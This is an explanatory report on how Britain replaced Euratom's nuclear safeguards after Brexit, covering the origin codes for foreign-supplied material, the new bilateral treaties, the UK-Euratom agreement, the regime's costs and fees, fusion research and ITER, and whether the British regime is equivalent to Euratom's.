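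British operators use one-letter codes to show which foreign conditions apply to nuclear material. S, A and C mark material subject to the agreements with Australia, the United States and Canada respectively. Australian uranium that has been through an American enrichment plant is marked T, because both countries' conditions apply. P marks other material supplied on condition of peaceful use, and N marks material that has no such foreign conditions but is still under British safeguards.

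Suppose that an enrichment plant in Britain receives 100 tonnes of Australian natural uranium and mixes it with 300 tonnes coded N. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. The plant turns the mixture into a product at 4.2 per cent, leaving depleted uranium at 0.2 per cent. Australia's share of the feed was a quarter, so a quarter of each output gets the code S:

| Material | Uranium (tonnes) | Uranium-235 (tonnes) | Coded S (tonnes of uranium) |
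|---|---|---|---|
| Feed, 0.7% | 400 | 2.8 | 100 |
| Enriched product, 4.2% | 50 | 2.1 | 12.5 |
| Depleted uranium, 0.2% | 350 | 0.7 | 87.5 |

Under the principle of proportionality, the operator works out the shares of natural and depleted uranium from the total weight of uranium. For enriched uranium, it uses the weight of uranium-235, because this isotope makes the material valuable and potentially dangerous.

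The difference matters if a fuel factory blends the 12.5 tonnes of Australian product with 12.5 tonnes of American-coded uranium at 2.1 per cent. The Australian uranium contains 525 kg of uranium-235 and the American about 262 kg, so two-thirds of the blend, or 16.7 tonnes, is coded S. If a reactor burns this fuel and 240 kg of plutonium forms in it, the same proportions would make 80 kg subject to America's conditions and 160 kg subject to Australia's, even though Australia never exported any plutonium.

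Operators divide losses in the same way. If 3 kg of that plutonium were unaccounted for, operators would deduct 2 kg from the Australian account. The amounts recorded under the codes must always add up to the physical stock.

The codes do not depend on who owns the material. Australia's conditions would be the same whether the plutonium belonged to a British power company or a Japanese one.

Because the codes are only accounting entries, companies can also swap them. If one company has ten tonnes of Australian-coded natural uranium in Britain, another has ten tonnes of uncoded natural uranium abroad, and each needs what the other has, they can apply to exchange the codes and avoid two shipments. DESNZ and ONR decide case by case and consult the supplier countries where necessary. The two batches must be of equal quality, so companies cannot move the Australian code from enriched uranium to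 the same weight of depleted uranium. For plutonium, the mixture of isotopes also counts.

Operators can drop the codes inside an agreed group of balance areas, known as a pool. They remove the code when material enters and put one back when it leaves, while keeping a running total for each supplier in the books.

Australia no longer knows where the atoms of its uranium are, but this matters little because an atom of uranium-235 from Australia is no more useful in a bomb than one from anywhere else. Australia can still verify that an equal quantity of equally good material remains in civil use, but only if the accounts are kept honestly. The value of these treaties therefore depends on the accounting system that ONR took over from Euratom.

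### The United States, Australia, Canada and Japan

The British government wanted the new treaties to take effect when Euratom's rules stopped applying. It succeeded with three of the four suppliers, and a diplomatic exchange of notes covered the gap for the fourth.

| Partner | Signed | In force | Earlier arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 May 2018 | 31 December 2020 | US–Euratom agreement of 1996 |
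| Australia | 21 August 2018 | 31 December 2020, British time | Australia–Euratom agreement; a British one of 1979 |
| Canada | 2 November 2018 | 31 December 2020 | Canada–Euratom agreement of 1959 |
| Japan | Notes, 22 February 2019; protocol, 16 December 2020 | Protocol, 1 September 2021 | British agreement of 1998, still in force as amended |

A government press release, *UK nuclear safeguards on track for EU exit* (2018), called Britain's agreement with the United States the first in an expected series. Britain signed it a month before its new safeguards agreement with the IAEA, so the drafters made it work with whichever IAEA agreement was in force. The US Department of State's *Nuclear energy* (2020) confirms the date it took effect.

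The agreement with the United States gives advance consent to much routine work. Without this, Sellafield might have needed American permission each time it handled a batch. Companies can enrich American-coded uranium up to 20 per cent and reprocess fuel at plants named in an annex. Enriching above 20 per cent requires conditions agreed in writing, and either government can demand talks on them within 40 days. Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium can be kept only in stores on lists the governments exchange. If the recipient wants to add a store, the other government has 30 days to acknowledge the change, which is treated as acknowledged if it doesn't reply.

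**Australia.** According to *Australia-United Kingdom Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, a page from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), Britain has been an important destination for Australian uranium for nearly four decades. Some of it fuels British power stations, and British plants enrich some for customers elsewhere. The new agreement essentially copies the obligations in Australia's agreement with Euratom. It also ended a 1979 bilateral treaty, which had been secondary since the Euratom agreement took over in 1982. The new agreement came into force at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020 in Britain (10 a.m. on 1 January 2021 in eastern Australia), when Euratom's rules ended there.

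**Canada.** The UK's agreement with Canada continues cooperation that had rested on a Canada–Euratom treaty older than Britain's membership of Euratom. The Government of Canada's *Exchange of Notes between Canada and EURATOM bringing into force the Agreement* (1959) dates that treaty to autumn 1959. BEIS reported that the Canadian Parliament approved the new agreement on 27 February 2019, about a month before the original exit date. It came into force on 31 December 2020, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2023). The agreement can also apply to tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in fusion research and nuclear weapons, and to equipment for handling it.

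A nuclear cooperation treaty needs an administrative arrangement that sets out the detailed procedures for carrying it out. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Canada and the UK sign a new administrative arrangement for nuclear cooperation* (2018) announced the two countries' arrangement on 22 November 2018. Governments do not publish these arrangements, so outsiders cannot check the procedures.

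Britain's existing treaty with Japan required Euratom safeguards on Japanese material in Britain, which would be impossible once Euratom's inspectors had left. In the notes of February 2019, the two governments confirmed how the old terms would operate after the exit. They also decided to amend the treaty itself and held talks on the amendment that June, according to BEIS's fourth statutory report.

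They signed the amendment only two weeks before the transition ended, and it took effect eight months after that. During those eight months, the treaty still referred to Euratom's safeguards, and trade relied on the understanding in the notes.

The amendment, printed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol amending the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2023), deleted Euratom's name, extended the treaty to technology such as blueprints and training, and added the rules on mixing uranium described above. If one side breaks the terms, the other can now demand the return of equipment as well as nuclear material. Japan can end cooperation if Britain explodes a nuclear device using anything covered by the treaty, while Britain can end it if Japan explodes any nuclear device, because Japan has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to have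 one.

### Material already in Britain

New treaties could set terms for future shipments, but Britain already had a large stock of foreign-supplied material, and Euratom had made the promises about it. Article 82 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* requires Britain to fulfil the specific obligations in Euratom's agreements with other countries for any nuclear items that were in Britain when the transition ended, or to agree other arrangements with the country concerned.

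For American, Australian, Canadian and Japanese material, the new and amended treaties were presumably those other arrangements. The first option matters for countries with which Britain has no treaty, and the British guidance gives Ukraine as an example. Euratom has an agreement with Ukraine, so Britain continues to honour the terms of that agreement for any Ukrainian-supplied items that were in Britain at the end of 2020. Article 82 does not cover items that arrived later.

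Ukraine is not a party to the Withdrawal Agreement, so it probably could not enforce Article 82 itself. Britain made the promise to the European Union and Euratom, which did not want suppliers to blame them for what Britain did with the material. Britain also has an interest in keeping the promise, because a supplier that saw it ignore inherited conditions would have little reason to trust it with new ones.

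Under the 2019 Regulations, operators must report foreign obligations separately. In 2025, the Office for Nuclear Regulation checked these reports and sent them through DESNZ to the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Euratom.

### The agreement with Euratom

Britain's treaty with Euratom came last. The European Commission's *EU-UK Agreement for cooperation on the safe and peaceful uses* gives the date of signature as 30 December 2020, the day before the transition ended, while British guidance gives 24 December. The parties had no time to ratify the treaty, so they applied it provisionally from 1 January 2021 until it entered into force on 1 May. Trade therefore had a legal framework during those four months, on the same terms as afterwards.

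The agreement is separate from the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, the main post-Brexit trade deal. The Council of the European Union's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2021) states that it does not supplement that deal. A dispute about fishing, for example, would therefore not appear to entitle either side to suspend nuclear cooperation.

Nuclear material under the UK-Euratom agreement must be subject to IAEA safeguards and to the domestic system of whichever party holds it, Euratom's or ONR's. Under Article 9, continued cooperation is "contingent upon the mutually satisfactory application" of both systems. The agreement does not define "satisfactory" or give Euratom a right to send inspectors to Britain. Euratom has to judge whether safeguards there are satisfactory from shared information, meetings of a joint committee and the IAEA's findings.

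It is unclear whether a dissatisfied party could stop cooperating under Article 9 or would have to use the slower procedure for serious breaches in Article 22. The second reading seems more likely, because Article 22 lists Article 9 among the obligations it covers, and its protections would mean little if either side could avoid them by declaring itself unsatisfied.

The recipient needs the supplier's written consent before sending equipment or technology to a third country. It needs consent to send nuclear material only when the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, require it. To avoid repeated requests, the two sides exchange lists of countries they approve in advance.

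Article 10 requires the other side's written consent before anyone enriches material covered by the agreement to 20 per cent uranium-235 or more, and the consent must state what the product is for. Ordinary power-station fuel is enriched well below that level, so the rule mainly affects specialised work such as making fuel for some research reactors.

Article 11 gives advance consent to reprocessing, subject to an annex. The two sides must first agree on a fuel cycle programme that sets out how the party will store, move and use the plutonium. Any use outside the programme, even for peaceful research, needs separate written terms. Because Britain stopped reprocessing in 2022, the article now matters more for plants in France than for Sellafield.

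The parties must first try to settle a dispute in the joint committee. If they fail, either can take it to three arbitrators under Article 21. Each side picks one, and those two choose a chairperson who is a national of neither side. If anyone misses the 30-day deadline for an appointment, the President of the International Court of Justice can make it. The arbitrators decide by majority, and their decisions bind both sides. The European Court of Justice has no role, which met the condition that had made continued Euratom membership so difficult for Theresa May.

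**Serious breach.** Article 22 lets either side suspend or end cooperation, wholly or partly, if the other seriously breaches the main obligations. If ONR stopped inspecting plants that held European uranium, for example, Euratom would first have to raise the matter in the joint committee, and the two sides would try to agree on a remedy and a timetable. Euratom could suspend the agreement only if Britain missed the deadline or the two sides could not agree within a reasonable time. It could then require Britain to return items that had come from the Community.

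As in the Japanese treaty, a nuclear explosion can also end cooperation. Any explosion by a member state without nuclear weapons would be enough, but one by Britain or France would have to involve something supplied under the agreement.

Britain's trade agreement with Euratom lasts 30 years, to the spring of 2051, and then renews automatically for ten years at a time unless one side gives six months' notice. It has no clause allowing either side to leave early unless the other breaches it. On paper, this makes the agreement harder to leave than Euratom itself, which Britain could leave on two years' notice.

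The main conditions continue after the agreement ends, for as long as the other party holds the material. They lapse if the material becomes practically irrecoverable, and both sides must accept the IAEA's judgement on that. Immobilising plutonium might eventually meet this test, but otherwise the conditions could last for thousands of years after the agreement ends.

### What trade with Europe lost

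The new agreement commits the parties to "facilitate trade", a much weaker promise than the nuclear common market's free movement of goods. A British exporter now has to apply for a licence to send a controlled item to an EU country and usually has to give details at least 30 days before it leaves. These requirements cover technical information as well as hardware. If a British engineering company expects to send reactor drawings to a partner in the EU, the government asks it for an estimate of the number of transfers, in bands from 1–99 to over 100,000, to pass on to Euratom.

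The agreement also bars either side from using its provisions to impede free movement within Euratom's common market or to frustrate Euratom's common supply policy. It has no equivalent clause for the British market, presumably because Britain has no common market or supply policy with other countries to protect.

The Euratom Supply Agency also no longer covers British fuel buyers, so a British power company now signs its own supply contracts. The agreement says only that the two sides will help each other to obtain nuclear goods "to such extent as is practicable". In a normal market, the company may prefer not having to wait for the Agency's signature. In a shortage, though, the Agency's duty to treat buyers equally might have helped a British company with little bargaining power. The Agency's remaining rights in Britain cover only material held for owners in the EU.

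### Fuel and medical isotopes since 2021

No published study seems to have measured the effect of leaving Euratom on British supplies of fuel or medical isotopes. BEIS's statutory reports ended in 2019, more than a year before Euratom's rules ceased to apply. ONR keeps its promises to supplier countries, according to its annual reports, but these include no data on deliveries, delays or prices.

The fuel trade never faced the feared gap between Euratom's treaties and Britain's own. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade expected Australian uranium to reach Britain without interruption under the new agreement. That is good evidence that the legal route stayed open, but it doesn't show whether the extra paperwork has made trade slower or more expensive.

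British hospitals do not need a nuclear cooperation agreement to import technetium-99m, the isotope most often used in scans. It is not plutonium, uranium or thorium, so it is not nuclear material under the 2019 Regulations. The legal part of the fear that hospitals would run short of isotopes was therefore largely mistaken.

The concern about delays at ports was more reasonable. Hospitals get technetium-99m from molybdenum-99, which loses half its activity every 66 hours, so nobody can stockpile it. A one-day delay cuts a delivery's activity by about 22 per cent and a two-day delay by about 40 per cent, so the hospital can scan fewer patients with it.

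British planners concentrated on this problem. BEIS reported that the health department met clinicians in February 2019 and that guidance on managing the effects on the National Health Service followed on 5 March. Many services were expected to be unaffected, and the health service was working with suppliers on changes to delivery times for the rest. Any delays would have come mainly from new border checks, which Britain would have faced on leaving the EU's customs arrangements even if it had stayed in Euratom.

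The later agreement makes the joint committee responsible for coordinating action to reduce the risk of isotope shortages, but it does not guarantee Britain a share of the supply. A shortage in British hospitals would not necessarily result from Brexit, since only a few reactors in the world make most of the molybdenum-99, and an unplanned shutdown at one of them can leave hospitals short inside or outside Euratom.

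## What did leaving cost?

Replacing Euratom's inspectors cost Britain little compared with the size of its nuclear industry. In 2018 BEIS estimated the net cost at £63 million over ten years, or roughly 10p a year per person. Fusion research involved much larger sums, but it is harder to say whether Britain lost money there, because the government later chose to expand its own research programme rather than rejoin Euratom's.

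### The government's estimate

BEIS compared the new regime with a Britain that had stayed in Euratom. Its estimate covers the ten financial years from April 2017 to March 2027, in 2017 prices. It treats everything ONR would spend before taking charge as a set-up cost:

| Period | ONR's set-up cost (£ million) |
|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 1.2 |
| 2018/19 | 8.9 |
| 2019/20 | 10.0 |
| April to December 2020 | 7.5 |
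| Total | 27.6 |

Only the first £10 million or so looks like ordinary set-up spending, mostly on recruitment, training and the new database. ONR expected to spend £10 million a year from April 2019, slightly more than it thought it would need once it was in charge. By then it planned to have a working regime and a full staff to pay. But Euratom's inspectors were still visiting British sites during the transition, so Britain was paying for two inspectorates at once. BEIS did not include the full cost of this overlap in the estimate it published for consultation, and later raised the estimate.

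The 21-month delay in ONR taking over from Euratom cost Britain around £5 million net. Britain kept contributing to Euratom's safeguards budget, at about £4 million a year on BEIS's figures, but did not yet have to pay the IAEA about £0.9 million a year for inspections. The net cost excludes the £17.5 million that ONR expected to spend in that time, since its staff would have cost about as much if they had already taken over.

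BEIS estimated other one-off costs at about £2 million. New equipment to support the IAEA's inspectors would cost £0.9 million, and nuclear operators would spend about £650,000 to adapt, nearly all of it on writing their accountancy and control plans. The remaining £600,000 would fall on schools and hospitals. BEIS did not know how many of them held nuclear material, so it assumed that someone at each of 6,500 schools and 2,400 hospitals would spend half a day reading the Regulations. That is almost certainly too many people, but the cost is only about £54 per site.

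One-off costs came to £29.8 million. BEIS added the running costs from January 2021, subtracted the contributions Britain would no longer make to Euratom, and discounted the results by 3.5 per cent a year. Discounting gives less weight to later spending, so £1 spent in 2026/27 counts as about 76p in 2018. On that basis the new regime would cost £84 million and save £21 million, a net present cost of £63 million. Without discounting, the net cost would be about £70 million.

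The published range is £53 million to £74 million. BEIS got the lower figure by combining its lowest costs with its highest estimate of the saving, and the higher figure by doing the opposite. The range is therefore wide for the uncertainties BEIS included, but BEIS allowed for no uncertainty in ONR's £27.6 million.

### Where the yearly gap comes from

BEIS expected the new regime to cost about £10.5 million a year once it was running, compared with the £4 million Britain had been paying towards Euratom's. The way Euratom paid for its inspectors helps explain the gap.

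Euratom spent about €20 million a year on safeguards operations, and BEIS estimated that staff and administration cost another €15 million, for a total of about £31 million. Britain accounted for 26 per cent of inspection days, so BEIS put the cost of safeguarding Britain at £8.1 million a year. That is about £8,100 for each of the roughly 1,000 days inspectors spent there, including a share of the cost of laboratories, computers and managers.

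Britain paid for this service through the European Union's general budget, not a separate subscription. It had contributed between 10.6 and 15.6 per cent of that budget in the previous four years. Applying the average of 12.8 per cent to Euratom's £31 million gives a British contribution of about £4 million. Euratom spent about twice that on inspecting Britain.

The other members subsidised Britain's inspections unintentionally. Contributions to the Union's budget depend mainly on the size of a country's economy, while the work of inspectors depends on its nuclear material, so Britain paid nothing extra for inspections of its large stock of plutonium.

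ONR expected to spend £9.5 million a year on a regime equivalent to Euratom's. The yearly gap therefore has four parts:

| Reason for the extra cost | Calculation | £ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain lost the cross-subsidy from other members | 8.1 − 4.0 | 4.1 |
| ONR costs more than Euratom for the same work | 9.5 − 8.1 | 1.4 |
| Britain pays for IAEA inspections, which Euratom's budget used to cover | | 0.9 |
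| Operators and hospitals have new duties | 0.08 + 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 6.55 |

The cross-subsidy makes up more than 60 per cent of the total. Britain loses this money, but the remaining members gain the same amount, provided that Euratom cut its spending when the British work stopped.

The £1.4 million is closer to the true cost of splitting one inspectorate into two. On these figures, ONR is about 17 per cent more expensive than Euratom, which could spread the cost of its managers and computer systems over inspections in 28 countries rather than one. BEIS thought the difference would be small because ONR already regulated the same sites for safety and security, so its safeguards staff could share buildings and support services with colleagues. BEIS had also hoped that accountancy and control plans would make inspection cheaper, but ONR dropped that expectation as it worked out the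 details. The £9.5 million now includes the cost of reviewing the plans.

### Which assumptions matter

The 26 per cent share looks like the weakest part of the calculation. BEIS took it from a single year, 2014, and applied it to all of Euratom's costs, including some that would have been the same without Britain. If a quarter of the £31 million was fixed, Britain would have been responsible for only about £6 million of the rest. The cross-subsidy would shrink from £4.1 million to about £2 million, and the extra cost of using ONR would grow from £1.4 million to about £3.5 million.

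The total increase would still be £5.5 million, because Britain used to pay £4 million and ONR was going to cost £9.5 million, whatever Euratom actually spent. The 26 per cent figure affects only how much of that increase we attribute to the lost subsidy and how much to a more expensive regulator.

The total depends much more on ONR's forecast of its own costs. BEIS tested the effect by raising and lowering that forecast by 10 per cent, a margin based on ONR's judgement about a service it had never run. BEIS's low and high estimates for every item give a yearly gap of about £4.6 million to £8.2 million.

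The comparison may also overstate the cost of leaving Euratom. Most of the £6.5 million gap exists because Britain stopped benefiting from the Union's general budget, and it would have stopped paying into that budget on leaving the Union even if it had somehow stayed in Euratom. The other members would then have had to agree on a direct British payment, and they had no obvious reason to accept less than the full £8.1 million. If they had insisted on that amount, leaving Euratom itself would account for only about £2.5 million a year, and leaving the Union would account for the rest.

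The forecast of operators' costs seems too low. BEIS expected the accountancy and control plans to cost the nuclear industry about £80,000 a year once they were in place. That is about £800 for each of the 100 or so facilities then under Euratom safeguards, enough for perhaps two or three days of a specialist's time. The companies that supplied the underlying figures were a good sample, representing about 80 per cent of British safeguards activity. But they were estimating the effort needed to follow plans they had not yet written, for a regulator that had not yet decided how much detail it wanted. BEIS also assumed that inspections would take no more of the operators' time than before.

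BEIS left out some costs altogether. It counted ONR's help with the new treaties and legislation, but not the work of its own officials or of British diplomats, or the Euratom cameras and instruments that Britain agreed to buy under the Withdrawal Agreement. It also excluded research from the start.

The government also chose to bear part of the cost. Britain could have met its obligations to the IAEA with fewer inspections and less reporting. BEIS costed that option while the safeguards bill was before Parliament and found it cheaper, but the government later promised a regime equivalent to Euratom's. It feared that lower standards would weaken Britain's position in talks about other countries' nuclear programmes, such as Iran's. BEIS called the additional administrative costs minor, which is fair if a good reputation in those talks is worth a few million pounds a year, though nobody had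 measured its value.

BEIS also compared the new regime with having no safeguards at all, and by that comparison the benefits are enormous. Without safeguards, Britain could not have imported nuclear fuel. Its nuclear power stations, which supplied about a fifth of its electricity, would have closed once they used up their stocks, and much of an industry with 87,000 workers would have gone with them. This is a good reason to have some replacement for Euratom, but we can't use it to judge whether leaving was worth the money, because Britain would also have had safeguards if it had stayed.

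### Who has paid since April 2022

BEIS's 2018 estimate assumed that taxpayers would fund the regime. They did for the first 15 months, but since 1 April 2022 ONR has recovered most of the cost from the operators it inspects.

ONR already charged the industry for its work on safety and security, recovering 97 per cent of its £71 million operating expenditure from operators in 2016/17. Operators had not paid for safeguards inspections, which check that material such as plutonium has not gone missing, because Euratom's inspectors were funded from the EU budget.

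BEIS's *The Draft Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations 20XX* (2020) forecast that ONR's safeguards work would cost £123 million over the ten years from April 2022. The figure includes expected inflation, and BEIS added 20 per cent because forecasters of public projects tend to underestimate costs.

The forecast is based on 7,242 person-days of work a year, at £980 a day. If one employee works about 220 days a year, that is about 33 people, within the 30 to 35 that ONR had expected to need for an equivalent regime. Their time would cost about £7.1 million a year, and training, computers and legal advice would make up the rest of the forecast.

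Without the 20 per cent margin, the forecast for 2022/23 is about £9.1 million. The 2018 estimate was £9.5 million in 2017 prices, which were lower, so ONR's expected costs had fallen slightly. Both forecasts predate the 2021 to 2023 surge in inflation, and BEIS used inflation projections from 2017 and 2018. The actual bills were probably higher in cash terms unless ONR found savings.

Inspecting sites and assessing operators' plans would take about half the money. Another 40 per cent would go on accountancy and the rest on management.

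BEIS divided the bill according to how much of ONR's work each operator was likely to need:

| Who would pay | Forecast fees over ten years (£ million) | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Sellafield | 59 | British government |
| Capenhurst | 26 | Other |
| Dounreay, a former reactor research site in Scotland | 9 | British government |
| EDF, which runs the power stations | 9 | Other |
| Springfields, a fuel factory in Lancashire | 9 | Other |
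| Magnox, which runs closed reactor sites | 6 | British government |
| Small holders | 6 | Various |
| Total (the rows do not add up exactly because of rounding) | 123 | |

Sellafield was expected to pay nearly half of the £123 million. Because the government owns Sellafield, Dounreay and Magnox through the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, about £74 million would pass from one public body to another. Other organisations would take over only about £49 million of the cost from the Treasury, or £5 million a year.

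BEIS counted the £49 million as a transfer rather than a new cost, because society as a whole is no richer or poorer when an operator pays a bill that the government used to pay. The change does affect fairness, since it makes the companies that benefit from nuclear trade pay for the checks the trade depends on.

Charging operators also changes how they behave. ONR charges them more when they need more of its time, so an operator that keeps careful accounts and answers quickly should pay less than one whose reports repeatedly contain errors. But BEIS saw that a company new to nuclear work might not tell ONR about its material in order to avoid an invoice, which would be bad for a system that depends on these declarations.

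The danger is greatest for small holders. Their £6 million, divided among the 130 or so small facilities that ONR regulated in 2025, comes to about £4,600 a year each. That would matter little to a large operator but might matter to a university department with a drum of uranium. BEIS thought the paperwork would also be a greater burden for small organisations, which did not already have a billing arrangement with ONR for safety and security. One of its options was to exempt them and have the government pay their share. DESNZ later said the fees covered "the majority" of ONR's costs, which suggests that the government still pays some of them, and the small holders' share is the most likely candidate.

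### What operators say they have paid

When DESNZ reviewed the Regulations in 2023, it asked the main operators what implementing them had cost. Most of those who gave a figure put it between £400,000 and £900,000 over about two and a half years.

BEIS had expected the whole nuclear industry to spend about £850,000 in that time, made up of £650,000 to adapt and £80,000 a year afterwards. One operator near the top of the reported range spent as much as BEIS had forecast for the whole industry. Two operators in the middle of the range would together have spent the £1.3 million that BEIS expected the regime to cost all British businesses until 2027.

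BEIS's 2018 estimate looks much too low, but the reported figures may include ONR's fees, which the estimate left out. The fees had been in force for about 15 months by mid-2023. EDF would have owed about £1 million for that period under the 2020 forecast, and Magnox about £670,000. Fees alone could therefore explain most of what a medium-sized operator reported.

Capenhurst would have owed nearly £3 million in fees and Sellafield more than £6 million, both far above the range most respondents reported. Either those two sites were not in that majority, or they gave no figure, or some respondents left fees out. If respondents did leave fees out, BEIS's forecast of compliance costs was wrong by a wide margin.

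DESNZ could not separate the two kinds of cost either. It accepted that the cost to business might exceed the original estimate, and hoped that a review of the fees, due before April 2027, would clarify this. Its sample was also tiny. The percentages it published for other questions are consistent with nine respondents, one of which may have been ONR.

The operators' other answers suggest that the cost really was underestimated. They told DESNZ that they had more administrative work and had taken money from other programmes to pay for it. None of the respondents identified an economic benefit to their organisation. This isn't surprising, because the main benefit was that trade carried on as before.

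The review does not report how much ONR spent on safeguards, so it cannot be used to check the £9.5 million, the largest figure in the original estimate. The government has compared forecast with actual costs only for the operators, whose costs were a small part of the estimate, and that part of the forecast was not very accurate.

### The Joint European Torus and ITER

Britain had more at stake in nuclear fusion than in any other part of Euratom's research. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, usually two forms of hydrogen, instead of splitting heavy ones. Euratom reportedly spent about £50 million a year on running the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment at Culham. That was more than seven times the yearly gap for safeguards, though Britain also paid towards Euratom's research budget.

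The torus ran its last experiments in December 2023, 40 years after it started. Britain's departure from Euratom probably did not affect the date. The machine was old, and European laboratories had long planned to move on to ITER, a much larger fusion device under construction in the south of France. Closing the torus would have ended most of Euratom's payments to Culham even if Britain had remained a member.

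Britain's place in ITER was a more lasting loss. Euratom is one of ITER's seven partners, and it supplies its share of the machine through Fusion for Energy, an agency in Barcelona that places contracts with companies and laboratories in the member states. Britain had no seat of its own in ITER, so when it left Euratom it lost its part in the project, and its companies lost their normal access to those contracts.

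Under the trade deal of December 2020, Britain could pay to rejoin Euratom's research programme and Fusion for Energy, and to join Horizon Europe, the Union's main research programme. But the European side held up British participation during a separate dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland, which lasted until the two sides agreed the Windsor Framework in February 2023. The delay kept British fusion researchers out of the programmes for more than two years.

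In September 2023 the British government agreed to join Horizon Europe but decided against joining Euratom's programme. It said the British fusion sector preferred this, and cited the time Britain had already missed and delays at ITER. Later events support the concern about ITER, whose managers in 2024 postponed the start of research operations to 2034.

This decision changes what we can blame on leaving Euratom. Britain was excluded from the programme between 2021 and 2023 because of Brexit and the disputes that followed, but it has been absent since then because it chose not to join when membership was on offer.

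### Paying for fusion at home

In place of Euratom's programme, the government promised up to £650 million until 2027 for fusion research in Britain, including training, new facilities and support for companies. Spread over four years, that would be about £160 million a year, or roughly 25 times the yearly gap for safeguards. In June 2025 the government promised £2.5 billion over five years, which includes money for a prototype fusion power station at West Burton in Nottinghamshire.

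Adding these sums to the cost of leaving would overstate it. Britain saved the fee for taking part in Euratom's programme, and it gets laboratories and trained staff for its money. It would probably have spent some of the money anyway, since work on the prototype began before it left Euratom. A proper estimate would compare the research Britain got with what the same money would have bought inside Euratom's programme. This comparison is very hard to make for a technology that has yet to produce commercial electricity.

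Some losses are easier to identify, even without a price. A British laboratory can build test equipment for fusion fuel but cannot replicate ITER, so British engineers will find it harder to learn from assembling and running it. If ITER works, companies in the member states will have experience that British competitors lack, though further delays would make the British decision to spend the money at home look better.

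The £650 million replacement was also narrower than the programme Britain had left, because it covered only fusion. Euratom pays for research on reactor safety, radioactive waste and radiation protection as well, and British groups in those fields lost the same access.

Britain has meanwhile looked for partners outside Europe. In September 2026, DESNZ's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026) announced that Britain and the United States were about to sign agreements to combine their expertise in fusion, computing and artificial intelligence, and to cooperate on regulating fusion energy. Such agreements can give British researchers access to American skills and machines, but they do not replace a share in ITER, to which the United States belongs separately.

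### The summits of 2025 and 2026

Britain and the European Union have been rebuilding their relationship since their first summit, on 19 May 2025. There they agreed a security and defence partnership and a Common Understanding, which set out a programme of further talks. At the second summit, in Brussels on 20 November 2026, the leaders reported the results of those talks.

The EU and the UK reaffirmed their commitment to carry out the Withdrawal Agreement in full in the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026). This general commitment covers the Euratom articles, so both sides still accept the 2020 settlement on plutonium and foreign-supplied material. They also reviewed the main trade deal and found it worked effectively, apart from certain barriers.

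On energy, the leaders concentrated on electricity and carbon. SteelOrbis' *EU and UK agree to strengthen steel trade cooperation and link emissions* (2026) reported that they had extended the energy chapter of the trade deal to 31 March 2028 and aimed to finish talks in 2027 on Britain taking part in the Union's electricity market. If those talks succeed, British nuclear power stations will find it easier to sell electricity across the Channel. Nuclear trade has its own treaty, so it did not depend on the extension.

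The best-publicised results of the 2026 EU-UK summit had little to do with nuclear energy. The main items in The Brussels Times' *EU-UK summit unlocks youth exchange plan and emissions trade breakthrough* (2026) are a scheme for young people to live abroad, fewer checks on food and a link between the two carbon markets. The detailed explainers that the British government published with the statement, listed in the Cabinet Office's *UK/EU Summit 2026* (2026), cover the same three subjects. A return to Euratom's fusion programme would have been important enough for its own explainer, so the leaders are unlikely to have agreed one. A smaller promise to cooperate on research could easily have gone unnoticed.

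The summit did show that Britain can rejoin a European programme after years away, since it will take part in Erasmus+, the Union's student exchange scheme, from 2027. The next good opportunity to rejoin the fusion programme comes in 2028, when the Union's next seven-year budget begins and the period covered by the original £650 million has ended. By then British researchers will have been outside Euratom's programme for seven years, and many of the contracts for building ITER will have gone to companies from other countries.

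## Is the British regime as good as the one it replaced?

The British safeguards regime covers much the same sites and material as Euratom's did, but it probably offers less protection against someone who falsifies the records. British inspectors visit far less often than Euratom's did and rely more on the operators' own measurements. No independent body seems to have published a comparison of the two regimes, although Britain promised the European Union that its regime would be equivalent to Euratom's.

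### The promise in Article 81

Article 81 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* requires Britain to run a safeguards system of "equivalent effectiveness and coverage" to the one Euratom provided there.

Coverage is the easier half of the comparison to check, and the British regime covers the same kinds of places that Euratom did. According to its *Safeguards Annual Report 2022*, ONR regulated ten reactor sites, two reprocessing and waste sites, an enrichment site, a fuel factory, several sites being decommissioned and more than 100 small holders of nuclear material. The 2019 Regulations apply to civil sites in general, so the government can't exempt a site by taking it off a list.

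The Office for Nuclear Regulation has reported one gap. It has no legal power to provide safeguards in the British Overseas Territories covered by the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. Work on a solution paused in 2025 and resumed that November. Article 81 probably doesn't require a solution, because it compares the new system only with what Euratom provided "in the territory of the United Kingdom".

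Effectiveness is harder to define precisely. An effective regime would probably catch a diversion, and catch it early, but the agreement doesn't specify how likely or how early detection must be. It also ties the British system to the three-way agreement between Britain, Euratom and the IAEA, which ended just as Britain had to start meeting the standard. The natural reading is that Britain must match what Euratom was doing in 2020 and need not copy later improvements.

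The Euratom articles don't name anyone to judge whether Britain has kept the promise, and Article 80 gives Britain "sole responsibility" for meeting its international obligations. But under the agreement's general disputes procedure, the EU could take a complaint to a joint committee and, if talks failed, to a panel of five arbitrators. If the case depended on the meaning of EU law, which here includes the Euratom Treaty, the panel would have to refer that question to the European Court of Justice. The court, whose jurisdiction Theresa May wanted to leave, could therefore still influence what counts as equivalent.

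The EU does not appear to have brought such a case, and it has little reason to. Its companies own less than a tonne of the separated plutonium in Britain, and Euratom can raise concerns about British safeguards under the nuclear cooperation agreement instead. A supplier such as Australia cannot use the arbitration procedure.

### What the government asked in 2023, and whom

The 2019 Regulations required a review of the regime before January 2024, and the British government carried it out itself. DESNZ chose a "light touch" review because the rules were less than three years old. It held a workshop for nuclear operators, met ONR and some operators separately, and sent both a short questionnaire. It also read the IAEA's reports for 2021 and 2022 and attended the IAEA's annual review with ONR in November 2022. It concluded that the Regulations had been "broadly successful" in meeting their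 four objectives.

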